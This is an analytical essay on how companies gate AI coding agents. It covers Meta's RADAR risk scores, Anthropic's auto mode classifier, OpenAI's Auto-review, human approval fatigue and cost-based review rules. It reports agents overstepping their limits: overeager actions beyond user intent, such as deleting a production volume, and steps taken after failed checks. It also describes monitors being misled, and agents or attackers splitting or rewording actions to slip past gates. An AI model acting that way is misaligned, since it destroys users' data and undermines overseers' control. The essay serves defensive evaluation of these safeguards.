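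The larger uncertainty is which part of RADAR produced the safety record, because Adams and colleagues report results only for the whole system. The source type, the runbook and its place on the allowlist are known before the agent writes any code. The risk score and the language-model review are available only once there is a change to assess. People write the exclusion rules in advance, but RADAR applies them to the files in the finished diff. The same record could come from an excellent risk score, or from a mediocre one applied to tasks that were rarely dangerous.

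Meta could partly separate these contributions with data it probably has. Many diffs that fail a stage still land after a person approves them. If the diffs stopped only by the risk score later caused far more incidents than similar diffs from the same runbook that passed, the score would be providing information that the label doesn't. Human review might prevent some of those incidents, so the comparison would tend to understate the score's value. To measure the effect of skipping human review, Meta would have to send reviewers a random sample of the automatically approved diffs.

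Adams and colleagues write that one unit of the company, which they call OrgA, set its limit for bots so loosely that it "effectively" bypassed the score and relied on the language-model review. Elsewhere they list OrgA among the units that use the 50% and 20% limits, and they don't explain the discrepancy. If OrgA did bypass the score, comparing its incident rate with that of stricter units would give the most direct evidence available of what the score adds for agents' diffs, but the paper combines the figures for all units.

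## Can a model judge an agent's action just before it runs?

RADAR reviews diffs, but an agent can also do harm with a command that never appears in a diff, as happened at PocketOS and possibly with Kiro. Coding agents used to guard against this by asking the user before almost every command. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer an alternative in which a second model reads a proposed action and allows or blocks it. Anthropic calls this auto mode in Claude Code, and OpenAI calls it Auto-review in its coding agent, Codex.

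Auto mode began as an option in March 2026. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August, and by mid-November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### What the reviewing models read

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Actions that only read files run immediately. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because version control can restore the old text. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

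The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again, reasoning step by step. It applies more than 20 rules against actions such as irreversible deletion, sending private data elsewhere and interfering with other people's work. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

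Codex relies more on its sandbox, which limits the files the agent can change and normally blocks network access. Auto-review examines an action only when the agent asks to go beyond those limits. According to OpenAI (2026), the reviewer can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one that the user has sufficiently authorised. The table draws on Anthropic's description and OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*.

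| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewing model receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and its tools' output |
| What happens after a block | The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way | The same |
| When it stops for a person | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 blocks in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

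Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't influence the classifier toward a bad decision. It also withholds tool output, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. This leaves the classifier with less information about the system. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent names one, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

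Both companies combine the second model with other safeguards. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends fixed rules that are checked before the classifier and that the classifier can't override.

### False alarms and misses

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The last column of the table uses a hypothetical base rate of one dangerous action in 1,000.

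| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Share of blocked actions that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1 in 92 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 1 in 6 |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. At the same base rate, only one in 167 changes that the first section's example gate stopped was harmful. A false alarm also does less harm here, because the agent can usually try another approach without involving anyone.

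The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples, runs from about 9% to 30%. The interval also assumes a random sample, but Anthropic collected cases that an employee had refused or that came to light afterwards, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. It found signs of approval but did not check whether they amounted to "consent for the blast radius of the action". For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, because the request, like a planning label, describes the task and not the actions.

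*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 (99%) and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask. Without Auto-review, all 720 would have stopped for a person, so it cut the number of stops by a factor of 240, in line with OpenAI's claim of roughly 200.

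The relevant measure of safety is recall, not the approval rate or the number of stops, because a reviewer that approved everything would have a 100% approval rate and no stops. Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases, but Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many cases there were, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. They also report that testers misled the reviewer, and they warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee.

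The snapshot is good evidence for the sandbox, which settled 93% of the actions by limiting what they could reach.

### People compared with the classifier

Anthropic argued for making auto mode the default because asking users for approval had stopped working. People who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading, which is called approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who is asked about five actions a day with one who is asked about 500, and argues that the second will probably approve a harmful action buried among routine ones. The problem predates AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues in which few users paid attention to, or understood, the permission screens shown when installing an app.

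Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions ran under automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

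| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier caught 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so having them check everything it allowed would have raised the total caught to 89.6%. But they might have read more carefully if they had been prompted less often.

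Fatigue explains only part of the result. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so even fresh testers approved roughly five in six. They may already have been in the habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the commands, or cared little about a test environment that contained nothing of theirs. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt and is more likely to recognise the database's name.

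The test also favors the classifier, because a clearly dangerous planted command has little to do with the task, while a real overeager action often looks like a sensible next step. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, repeating them across 1,053 people would give a precise figure for people but a much less precise one for the classifier. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the people or the classifier blocked in this experiment, so the comparison covers recall but not precision.

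People did far better in another study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, such as booking a ride, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or denied each action, using plain-language descriptions, blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

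The two studies aren't directly comparable. Yan's sessions were short, and suspicious requests were so frequent that participants had reason to stay alert. Some of the extra actions were harmless favours, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of this group approved. But the result suggests that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention and that fewer, clearer prompts could help.

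In a second group, a model decided which actions to refer to the participant. It correctly referred all seven extra actions, but the participants then approved 46% of them, so a system that leaves the final decision to a person can still let through many of the actions its model flagged.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also have flagged auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons, which would lower that group's rate even if auto mode were no safer.

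Willison (2026), who writes about AI tools on his weblog, accepts that a classifier is better than constant confirmation, but points to the 11% that it missed and asks for more independent evidence. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to manual review for work that touches other teams.

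### Tests by outside researchers

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. One task was to cancel a user's stale computing jobs when other people's jobs had similar names. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 (81.0%). The classifier doesn't review some types of action, but it allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did review (70.3%).

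Ji and colleagues say these rates can't be compared with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They tested one agent model and the April 2026 version of auto mode, which Anthropic has since changed. Their results still support the warning in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear.

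Surprisingly, auto mode missed a larger share of unsafe actions when the blast radius was smaller. It missed 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request covered a wide range of targets. It seems to have reacted more to how many things an action touched than to whether the user had permission to touch them, although the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. In high-impact environments, such as production, it missed fewer unsafe actions than in low-impact ones (74.7% against 88.1%) but blocked many more safe ones (34.8% against 9.2%). It was stricter when more was at stake, but not much better at distinguishing safe actions from unsafe ones.

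The text of a command often doesn't reveal its effect. The same cleanup command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file it reads. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sandbox and records what it does. A model then compares those effects with the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

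The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which the harm came from code that the command would run. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a broader set of 682 tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Neither the agent nor the classifier used an Anthropic model in this comparison, so the 62.7% and 14.8% figures don't describe auto mode as Anthropic runs it.

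Each dangerous task also had a harmless twin with the same request and command. In a version of the test outside Claude Code, a model blocked 61.8% of the twins when it had to predict a command's effects, but only 1.0% when it could read the observed effects. Harm was low in both cases, at 3.9% with prediction and 7.8% with observation, so observation mainly improved precision.

Caper does its trial run in a sandbox disconnected from the network, so it can record an attempt to contact an outside service but not what the service would have done. Wu and colleagues also note that a program may behave differently the next time it runs. The median time per decision was 3.2 seconds, about the same as for the model without the trial run.

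### Do people read plans more carefully than actions?

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. In its August post, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of plans, and interprets this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. If so, human review might be more useful at the planning stage.

The approval rate for actions is weak evidence by itself that people overlook danger, because nearly all commands are harmless and even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence. The rates also don't show how many plans and actions a person reviews. Someone who sees one plan and 50 action prompts in a session would reject an average of 0.39 plans and 1.5 actions.

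Users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to risk, such as preferring another design, noticing a missing feature or wanting to add a detail. Rejecting the plan is a natural way to ask for these changes. Anthropic doesn't say why users rejected plans. Users have fewer reasons to reject a command, since it's usually a small step in work they have already requested.

Plans also give people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and file-edit previews as the most informative things that agents ask people to approve, and single-line commands as the least. Better prompts might therefore make single-line commands easier to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that a prompt could show whether the user could recover from the action.

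The figures are consistent with people paying more attention to plans, but nobody has planted a dangerous step in a plan and measured how many people catch it, as Anthropic did for commands. Yan's third group gives some reason to doubt that deciding in advance helps. Before the assistant began, these participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked 39.6% of the extra actions, compared with 59.6% for people who had set no rules. Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment, so the difference may not be entirely due to the rules.

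Reading a specific plan may well be a better use of a person's limited attention than setting a general rule, but a plan can't list a step that the agent adds only after something goes wrong. In several of the incidents that Anthropic describes, the agent overstepped after a login error, a failed upload or a failed deployment check, taking actions that were not in any plan the user could have read.

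## How should a risk estimate set an autonomy level?

Reviewing a change takes time, and reviewers miss many faults, so a company needs a rule for which of an agent's changes a person should read. A review pays when

q × p × H > c

Here p is the chance that the change would cause an incident if nobody reviewed it, H is the cost of that incident, q is the chance that a reviewer would catch the fault, and c is the cost of the review. The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average. Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which a review is worth its cost:

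p > c ÷ (q × H)

Suppose a review costs $50 and catches 30% of faults. If an incident would cost $500,000, the review is worth its cost when the chance that the change causes an incident is above 1 in 3,000. If the change goes to every server at once and an incident would cost $5 million, that threshold falls to 1 in 30,000.

No single probability cut-off suits both changes. If the company reviews only changes with a chance of failure above 1 in 3,000, a fleet-wide change with a 1 in 4,000 chance goes unreviewed, although a $50 review would save $375 on average. If it lowers the cut-off to 1 in 30,000, reviewers must also read small-reach changes with a 1 in 25,000 chance, where each review saves $6.

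The cut-off should apply to p × H, the expected loss from the first section, expressed in money. With these numbers, review is worth its cost when the expected loss is above c ÷ q, or $167. Suppose an outage costs $10,000 for each minute in which all users lose service. The 400-line refactor from the first section then has an expected loss of $20 and the one-line flag has an expected loss of $250, so only the flag needs a reviewer. Releasing the flag to 5% of users first would cut its expected loss by 95%, to $12.50, provided that a failed rollout stops there. The flag would then not need a reviewer, who would remove only 30% of the expected loss.

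### Where the inputs come from

The cost of review is the easiest to estimate. Arulpragasam and colleagues report that about four approvers review each change at the Royal Bank of Canada, spending an average of 10 minutes each. At an assumed $75 an hour, those roughly 40 minutes cost about $50. This excludes the author's time. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of active author time between sending a change for review and submitting it.

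Kapel and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that infrastructure failures cost $100,000 an hour and failures of critical applications cost up to $1 million an hour. At the higher rate, a half-hour failure costs $500,000 and a five-hour failure costs $5 million.

The chance that a reviewer catches the fault is the least certain input. In a footnote, Adams and colleagues write that experts examined every production incident among the diffs RADAR reviewed, and they seem to mean that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If there were about 18 such incidents, as estimated earlier, that result is compatible with a true catch rate of up to about 15%. Human review may have added very little for these diffs, which had already passed several checks. The footnote does not cover riskier diffs, whose faults may be easier to see.

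The catch rate also depends on how much people have to review. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands after they had seen many prompts. Each extra review can therefore make the others less effective, and the $50 doesn't include this effect. Bhati proposes giving human attention its own budget, alongside money and risk, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Three policies on 100,000 changes

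Suppose agents make 100,000 changes, and 20 of them would cause an incident if nobody reviewed them. One policy exempts from review the half of the changes labeled routine during planning, which contains 30% of the potential incidents. A second exempts the half with the lowest risk scores, which contains 15.4% of the potential incidents, as in Meta's 2023 test. A third exempts only the changes that both of the other policies would exempt. All the figures except the 15.4% are assumptions, including the costs and the 30% catch rate carried over from above.

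| Policy | Changes that skip review | Potential incidents among them | Incidents that happen | Total cost if each costs $500,000 | Total cost if each costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 14.0 | $12.0 million | $75.0 million |
| Label | 50,000 | 6 | 15.8 | $10.4 million | $81.5 million |
| Score | 50,000 | 3.1 | 14.9 | $10.0 million | $77.1 million |
| Both required | 25,000 | 0.9 | 14.3 | $10.9 million | $75.1 million |
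| Review nothing | 100,000 | 20 | 20.0 | $10.0 million | $100.0 million |

About half as many potential incidents skip review under the score policy as under the label policy. But the number of incidents that happen falls by less than one, because reviewers catch only 30% of the faults in the changes they read. Raising that rate to 50% under the score policy would prevent about 3.4 more incidents.

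No policy is best for every kind of change. If incidents cost $500,000, reviewing half of the changes, chosen by score, costs about the same as reviewing none, but if they cost $5 million, reviewing everything is slightly cheaper than any alternative.

Splitting the riskier half of changes into smaller groups leads to a better choice than using its average risk. In Meta's test, the riskiest tenth of diffs accounted for 27.9% of incidents and the next 40% accounted for 56.7%. Applied to the 20 potential incidents, those shares give a rate of 1 in 1,800 changes for the riskiest tenth and 1 in 3,500 for the next group. At $500,000 an incident, review saves more than it costs only for the riskiest tenth, and limiting review to that group lowers the total cost to $9.7 million.

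These results depend on the base rate, which is one incident in 5,000 changes here. At the 1 in 594 that Meta measured in 2023, even the safest half would average one incident in about 1,900 changes, and a $50 review would save $78. A company with that base rate and these costs shouldn't let half of its changes skip review based on the score alone. RADAR applies its 50% limit only to runbooks that have also passed other checks.

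The third policy frees exactly a quarter of the changes and lets through about one potential incident only if the label and the score are independent. In practice, they may miss the same potential incidents. Cloudflare's switch-off in December 2025, for example, probably looked like a routine task and a tiny edit. If the label missed every potential incident that the score missed, requiring both would still let three through. The label can also be an input to the score. The most influential input to the Canadian bank's model was whether the ticket described a "standard change", which is itself a planning label.

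### Equal shares, unequal damage

A stricter rule will almost always miss fewer incidents, so rules should be compared when they free the same number of changes. Requiring both signals looks three times as safe as using the score alone, but it frees half as many changes, so it should be compared with the quarter of changes that the score rates safest. If the incidents in the safest half were spread evenly, that quarter would contain about 1.5 of them, or fewer if the score can still rank changes by risk within that half. The advantage of requiring both signals is therefore at most 0.6 incidents and could be zero.

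This problem affects the closest published comparisons. The Canadian bank's model caught 63% of the changes that led to major incidents and the bank's questionnaire caught 20%, but the two may have flagged very different shares of all changes. At its test error rates, the model would flag about 11% of changes in everyday work and catch almost six times as many harmful ones as picking the same number of changes at random. If the questionnaire flagged 3%, it caught more than six times as many as random selection would, and the model caught more mainly because it flagged more. Such a small share is plausible because the bank's ratings were heavily concentrated at "low risk".

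ING's headline comparison has a different flaw. Kapel and colleagues report a "weighted recall" of 0.56 for the bank's rules and 0.91 for their preferred model, and describe the 0.56 as the share of relevant cases found. But their formula averages the recall for harmful and harmless changes, weighted by the number of each, which is the same as accuracy. Only 2.4% of changes caused an incident, so a rule that flagged nothing would score about 0.98. The AUC figures given earlier are better evidence, but they compare two ratings of the planned change, not a label with a signal from the finished change.

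Abreu and colleagues set a better standard by comparing all their models at the same share of stopped diffs. They also point out that stopping 10% of diffs at random would catch 10% of incidents on average, so a useful model must catch more. Mockus and colleagues also used equal shares when they found that Meta's risk models caught more incidents than its expert path lists. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of human categories with a trained score, but both relied on the files in the finished diff. No published study appears to score the same changes with both a planning label and a change-time signal and count incidents at equal shares.

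Even when two rules free the same share of changes, comparing them by the number of incidents they miss can favor the wrong one. In the example, the label and the score each free 50,000 changes. If the label's six missed incidents cost $500,000 each, the total is $3 million. If one of the score's three missed incidents is a fleet-wide failure that costs $5 million and the other two cost $500,000 each, its total is $6 million, so the label is the better rule despite missing more incidents. A score that predicts only the probability of failure is prone to this mistake because it rates a one-line flag change as safe.

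### Ceilings and vetoes

One way to combine the two signals is to let the label set the highest autonomy level for a task and let change-time signals lower it but never raise it:

allowed level = the lower of (the label's ceiling, the level the finished change supports)

At PocketOS, a "routine, staging only" label would have let the agent work alone until it tried to delete a production volume. That command would have lowered its autonomy level, and the agent would have had to ask first. If a team instead labels a task "needs approval" and the agent changes only a comment, a person still has to review the change, which wastes about $50.

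That asymmetry is deliberate, because the person who assigns a task may know things that aren't in the diff, such as an upcoming audit. An agent can also influence its own score by splitting or rewording a change, but it can't alter a label that somebody else set. The drawback is that an overcautious label stays in force until a person revises it.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a general way to adjust an agent's authority as evidence changes. Whoever delegates the work sets a ceiling. The agent's authority shrinks when the evidence supporting it no longer applies and can recover when new evidence arrives, but it never exceeds the ceiling. Each change in authority gets a new version number. If an agent's limit shrinks while an approved trade is queued, the system rejects the order because its approval carries the old number.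 An approved diff that is applied days later could need the same check. Shajari tested the design only in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker.

Some teams let the estimate raise autonomy as well. *Giving agents dynamic autonomy* (Rossi, 2026) describes how Unblocked handles bug reports. Unblocked sells tools for coding agents and was a partner on the article. An AI system rates how risky the fix would be and how confident it is that it can make the fix. If risk is low and confidence is high, the system writes the code and opens a pull request. If risk is high and confidence is low, it writes a ticket for a person. In cases between these, it messages somebody who can answer its questions.

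This approach is flexible, but the AI system rates its own work, as requesters did with the Canadian bank's questionnaire. If the confidence and risk ratings are also combined into one score, high confidence can offset high risk. An agent that is certain about a dangerous command could then end up in the middle band when it should stop.

Irreversible acts need fixed rules, because for very large losses the review rule requires probabilities that nobody can check. If a change could cost $500 million, the threshold is a failure probability of 1 in 3 million. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in N takes about 3N changes without a failure, so checking this threshold would take about 9 million.

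| Cost of an incident | Review pays above | Failure-free changes needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 |
| $5 million | 1 in 30,000 | 90,000 |
| $500 million | 1 in 3 million | 9 million |

A large company can collect 90,000 comparable changes, but probably not 9 million before the agent's model or the system changes, so a low score is no reason to let such a change through. A veto can instead cover a list of acts, whatever their score: deleting data that has no tested backup, sending private data outside the company, or granting somebody lasting access. The list has to be short, or people will approve its prompts by habit. For the worst of these acts, withholding the credential is safer than asking a person to approve them, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved.

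### From score to probability

The review rule needs a probability, but most risk models produce only a ranking. Kapel and colleagues trained three models on the same changes. For each model, they chose the cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 100, that gave the best validation result. The cut-offs were 99, 98 and 17, so a score of 50 would count as safe under two of the models and risky under the third.

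Standard calibration tests don't help much with rare incidents. Shahini and colleagues tested three models, and the best calibrated one's predicted probabilities differed from observed rates by an average of 3 percentage points on one dataset and 9 on the other, before any correction. A 3-point gap is accurate enough for ordinary bugs, but it is 90 times the 1-in-3,000 threshold. At Meta's 2023 base rate, a useless model that gave every diff a probability of zero would have an average gap of only 0.17 points.

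A more practical method is to divide past changes into bands by score and count the incidents in each. For the safest half of Meta's test diffs, this gives the rate of 1 in 1,900 used above, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 in 1,450 to 1 in 2,600. A company can use each band's rate in the review rule, and should recount incidents whenever it changes the agent or the model behind it.

The cut-off should then come from costs. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, the Prime Video study, tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.5 and chose 0.2 because it gave the best F1, a measure that doesn't include the cost of an incident. If the model's output were a true probability, a $50 review that catches 30% of incidents would break even at a cut-off of 0.2 only if an incident cost about $830, and an outage during live sport costs far more.

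### A budget for many small risks

A thousand changes can each fall below the review threshold and together carry more risk than the company would accept. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates this with 50 purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company is willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a supplier's price suddenly rises, many agents decide to buy at once.

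Gates that checked each order separately approved every one, and the total loss exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. The gates were safe with ten agents, but with a thousand the loss reached 48 times the limit. A shared budget kept the total loss within the limit in all 300 runs. Before each order, the system deducted a pessimistic estimate of the loss, 52% of the order's value, from the budget, and refused the order if too little was left.

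The budget also limited how much an attacker could transfer by splitting it into small orders. When an attacker broke a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass, the separate gates let all of it through. The budget let through $459,000, however finely the attacker divided the transfer. A circuit breaker that halted the agents once losses reached the limit did worse than the budget, because the orders had already gone out by then. When loss reports were delayed, losses under the circuit breaker ended at 2.2 times the limit.

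This safety meant that less work got done, because the budget let through all the routine orders before the price rise but only 14% of the orders during it. The budget also relied on each order being charged correctly. If someone misclassified an order, or one event caused losses that the system had treated as unrelated, the real loss could still exceed the limit. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a related control that prices each action against a remaining reserve and escalates or downgrades any action that doesn't fit.

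For code changes, a team could set a daily budget for expected loss, subtract the expected loss of each unreviewed change, and have a person review further changes once the budget runs out. A hundred changes with an expected loss of $100 each would use up a $10,000 budget, even though each is below the $167 threshold. The budget matters most when changes share a weakness, such as the same mistaken instruction in a runbook, because they can then all fail on the same day. Subtracting only the average loss would understate that risk, so related changes should use up more of the budget.

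### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a gate blocks a change and the change never lands, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains it with loans. A lender's records show which approved applicants repaid, so the lender can use them to test a stricter rule but not a looser one, because the rejected applicants never had a loan to repay. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes a similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, which occurs when only some patients get the definitive test.

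Giving agents more autonomy usually means adopting a looser rule. Suppose reviewers rejected 2,000 of 100,000 changes, and a new rule would have let 1,000 of those go ahead. Because those 1,000 changes were never applied, anywhere from 0 to 1,000 of them could have caused incidents. That uncertainty is far larger than the 20 or so incidents in the rest of the data.

Records of reviewed changes cause a subtler error, because reviewers may have removed faults before the changes landed. When 14 reviewed changes cause incidents, the number without review would have been 20 if reviewers catch 30% of faults, or 28 if they catch half. A model retrained on such records could learn that heavily reviewed types of change are safe and recommend that they skip review, even though review is what made them safe.

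When outcomes are missing, it can be impossible to tell which of two models makes worse large errors. In an example from *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026), only a quarter of outcomes are known, and half of those are failures. One model always predicts success and the other always predicts failure. They perform equally well on the known cases, but either could be far worse overall, depending on the unknown outcomes.

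Recovering some hidden outcomes reduces uncertainty, especially if researchers choose them well. In Mansouri's experiments with loan data, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty when the method picked the most informative cases, but only 16% when it picked at random. A blocked change has no recorded outcome to reveal, so a team would have to produce one by running the change on an isolated copy or a very small canary.

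A randomised trial avoids part of the problem. D’Amour discusses a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for two decision processes, each applied to a random half of the cases. Applied to changes, the difference in the total cost of their errors is

(1 + k) × (difference in the share let through that fail) − k × (difference in the share let through)

where k is the cost of blocking a harmless change, relative to the cost of letting a harmful one through. Both shares are fractions of all changes in the group, and both are observable. If the two processes let the same share through, the second term is zero, and the one with fewer incidents is better whatever the value of k. That is the formal case for comparing rules at equal shares. The result assumes that one change's outcome doesn't depend on the decisions about others, which fails when one change triggers a fault in another.

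### A test that would decide it

A company could compare planning labels with change-time signals directly:

1. Record the label before the agent starts, and don't revise it.
2. Record the score when the change is finished, before anyone decides whether to release it.
3. Give every change the same review, without showing reviewers either signal.
4. Count both the incidents that happen and the faults reviewers catch that would have caused one.
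5. Set the score's cut-off so that it frees as many changes as the label does, then compare how many potential incidents each would have let through.

The third step is essential because if changes labeled risky got extra review, as they did at the UK financial firms, they would cause fewer incidents and the labels would look less accurate than they were. The vetoes on irreversible acts can stay in place during the test, as long as the analysis excludes those changes for both rules.

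The main obstacle is the number of incidents needed. If the label misses 30% of potential incidents and the score misses 15%, and each rule applies to a separate group of changes, the usual formula gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

potential incidents per group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At 20 potential incidents per 100,000 changes, each group needs about 590,000 changes, or 1.18 million altogether.

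Scoring the same changes with both rules requires fewer incidents, because each incident then tests both rules. Only the incidents on which the rules disagree affect the result. If the rules miss incidents independently, about 123 incidents are enough, or 615,000 changes. The label would miss about 31 of these that the score catches, and the score would miss about 13 that the label catches. If the rules tend to miss the same incidents, so that both miss 10%, about 85 incidents, or 425,000 changes, would be enough.

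How long it takes to collect enough changes depends on the company. At RADAR's peak of 25,000 diffs a day, collecting 615,000 changes would take 25 days. ING recorded about 4,000 changes a year that caused serious incidents, so it could collect 123 of them in about 11 days. The Royal Bank of Canada had about 183 changes that caused major incidents in five and a half years, so it would need nearly four years to collect as many.

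These samples would all be too small to compare the rules by damage. If one incident in 20 is fleet-wide, 123 incidents would include only about six fleet-wide failures, and any one of them could decide the result. A company could supplement the test by writing harmful fleet-wide changes and scoring them without releasing them, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. That would measure how often each rule stops such a change, but not how often agents make one.
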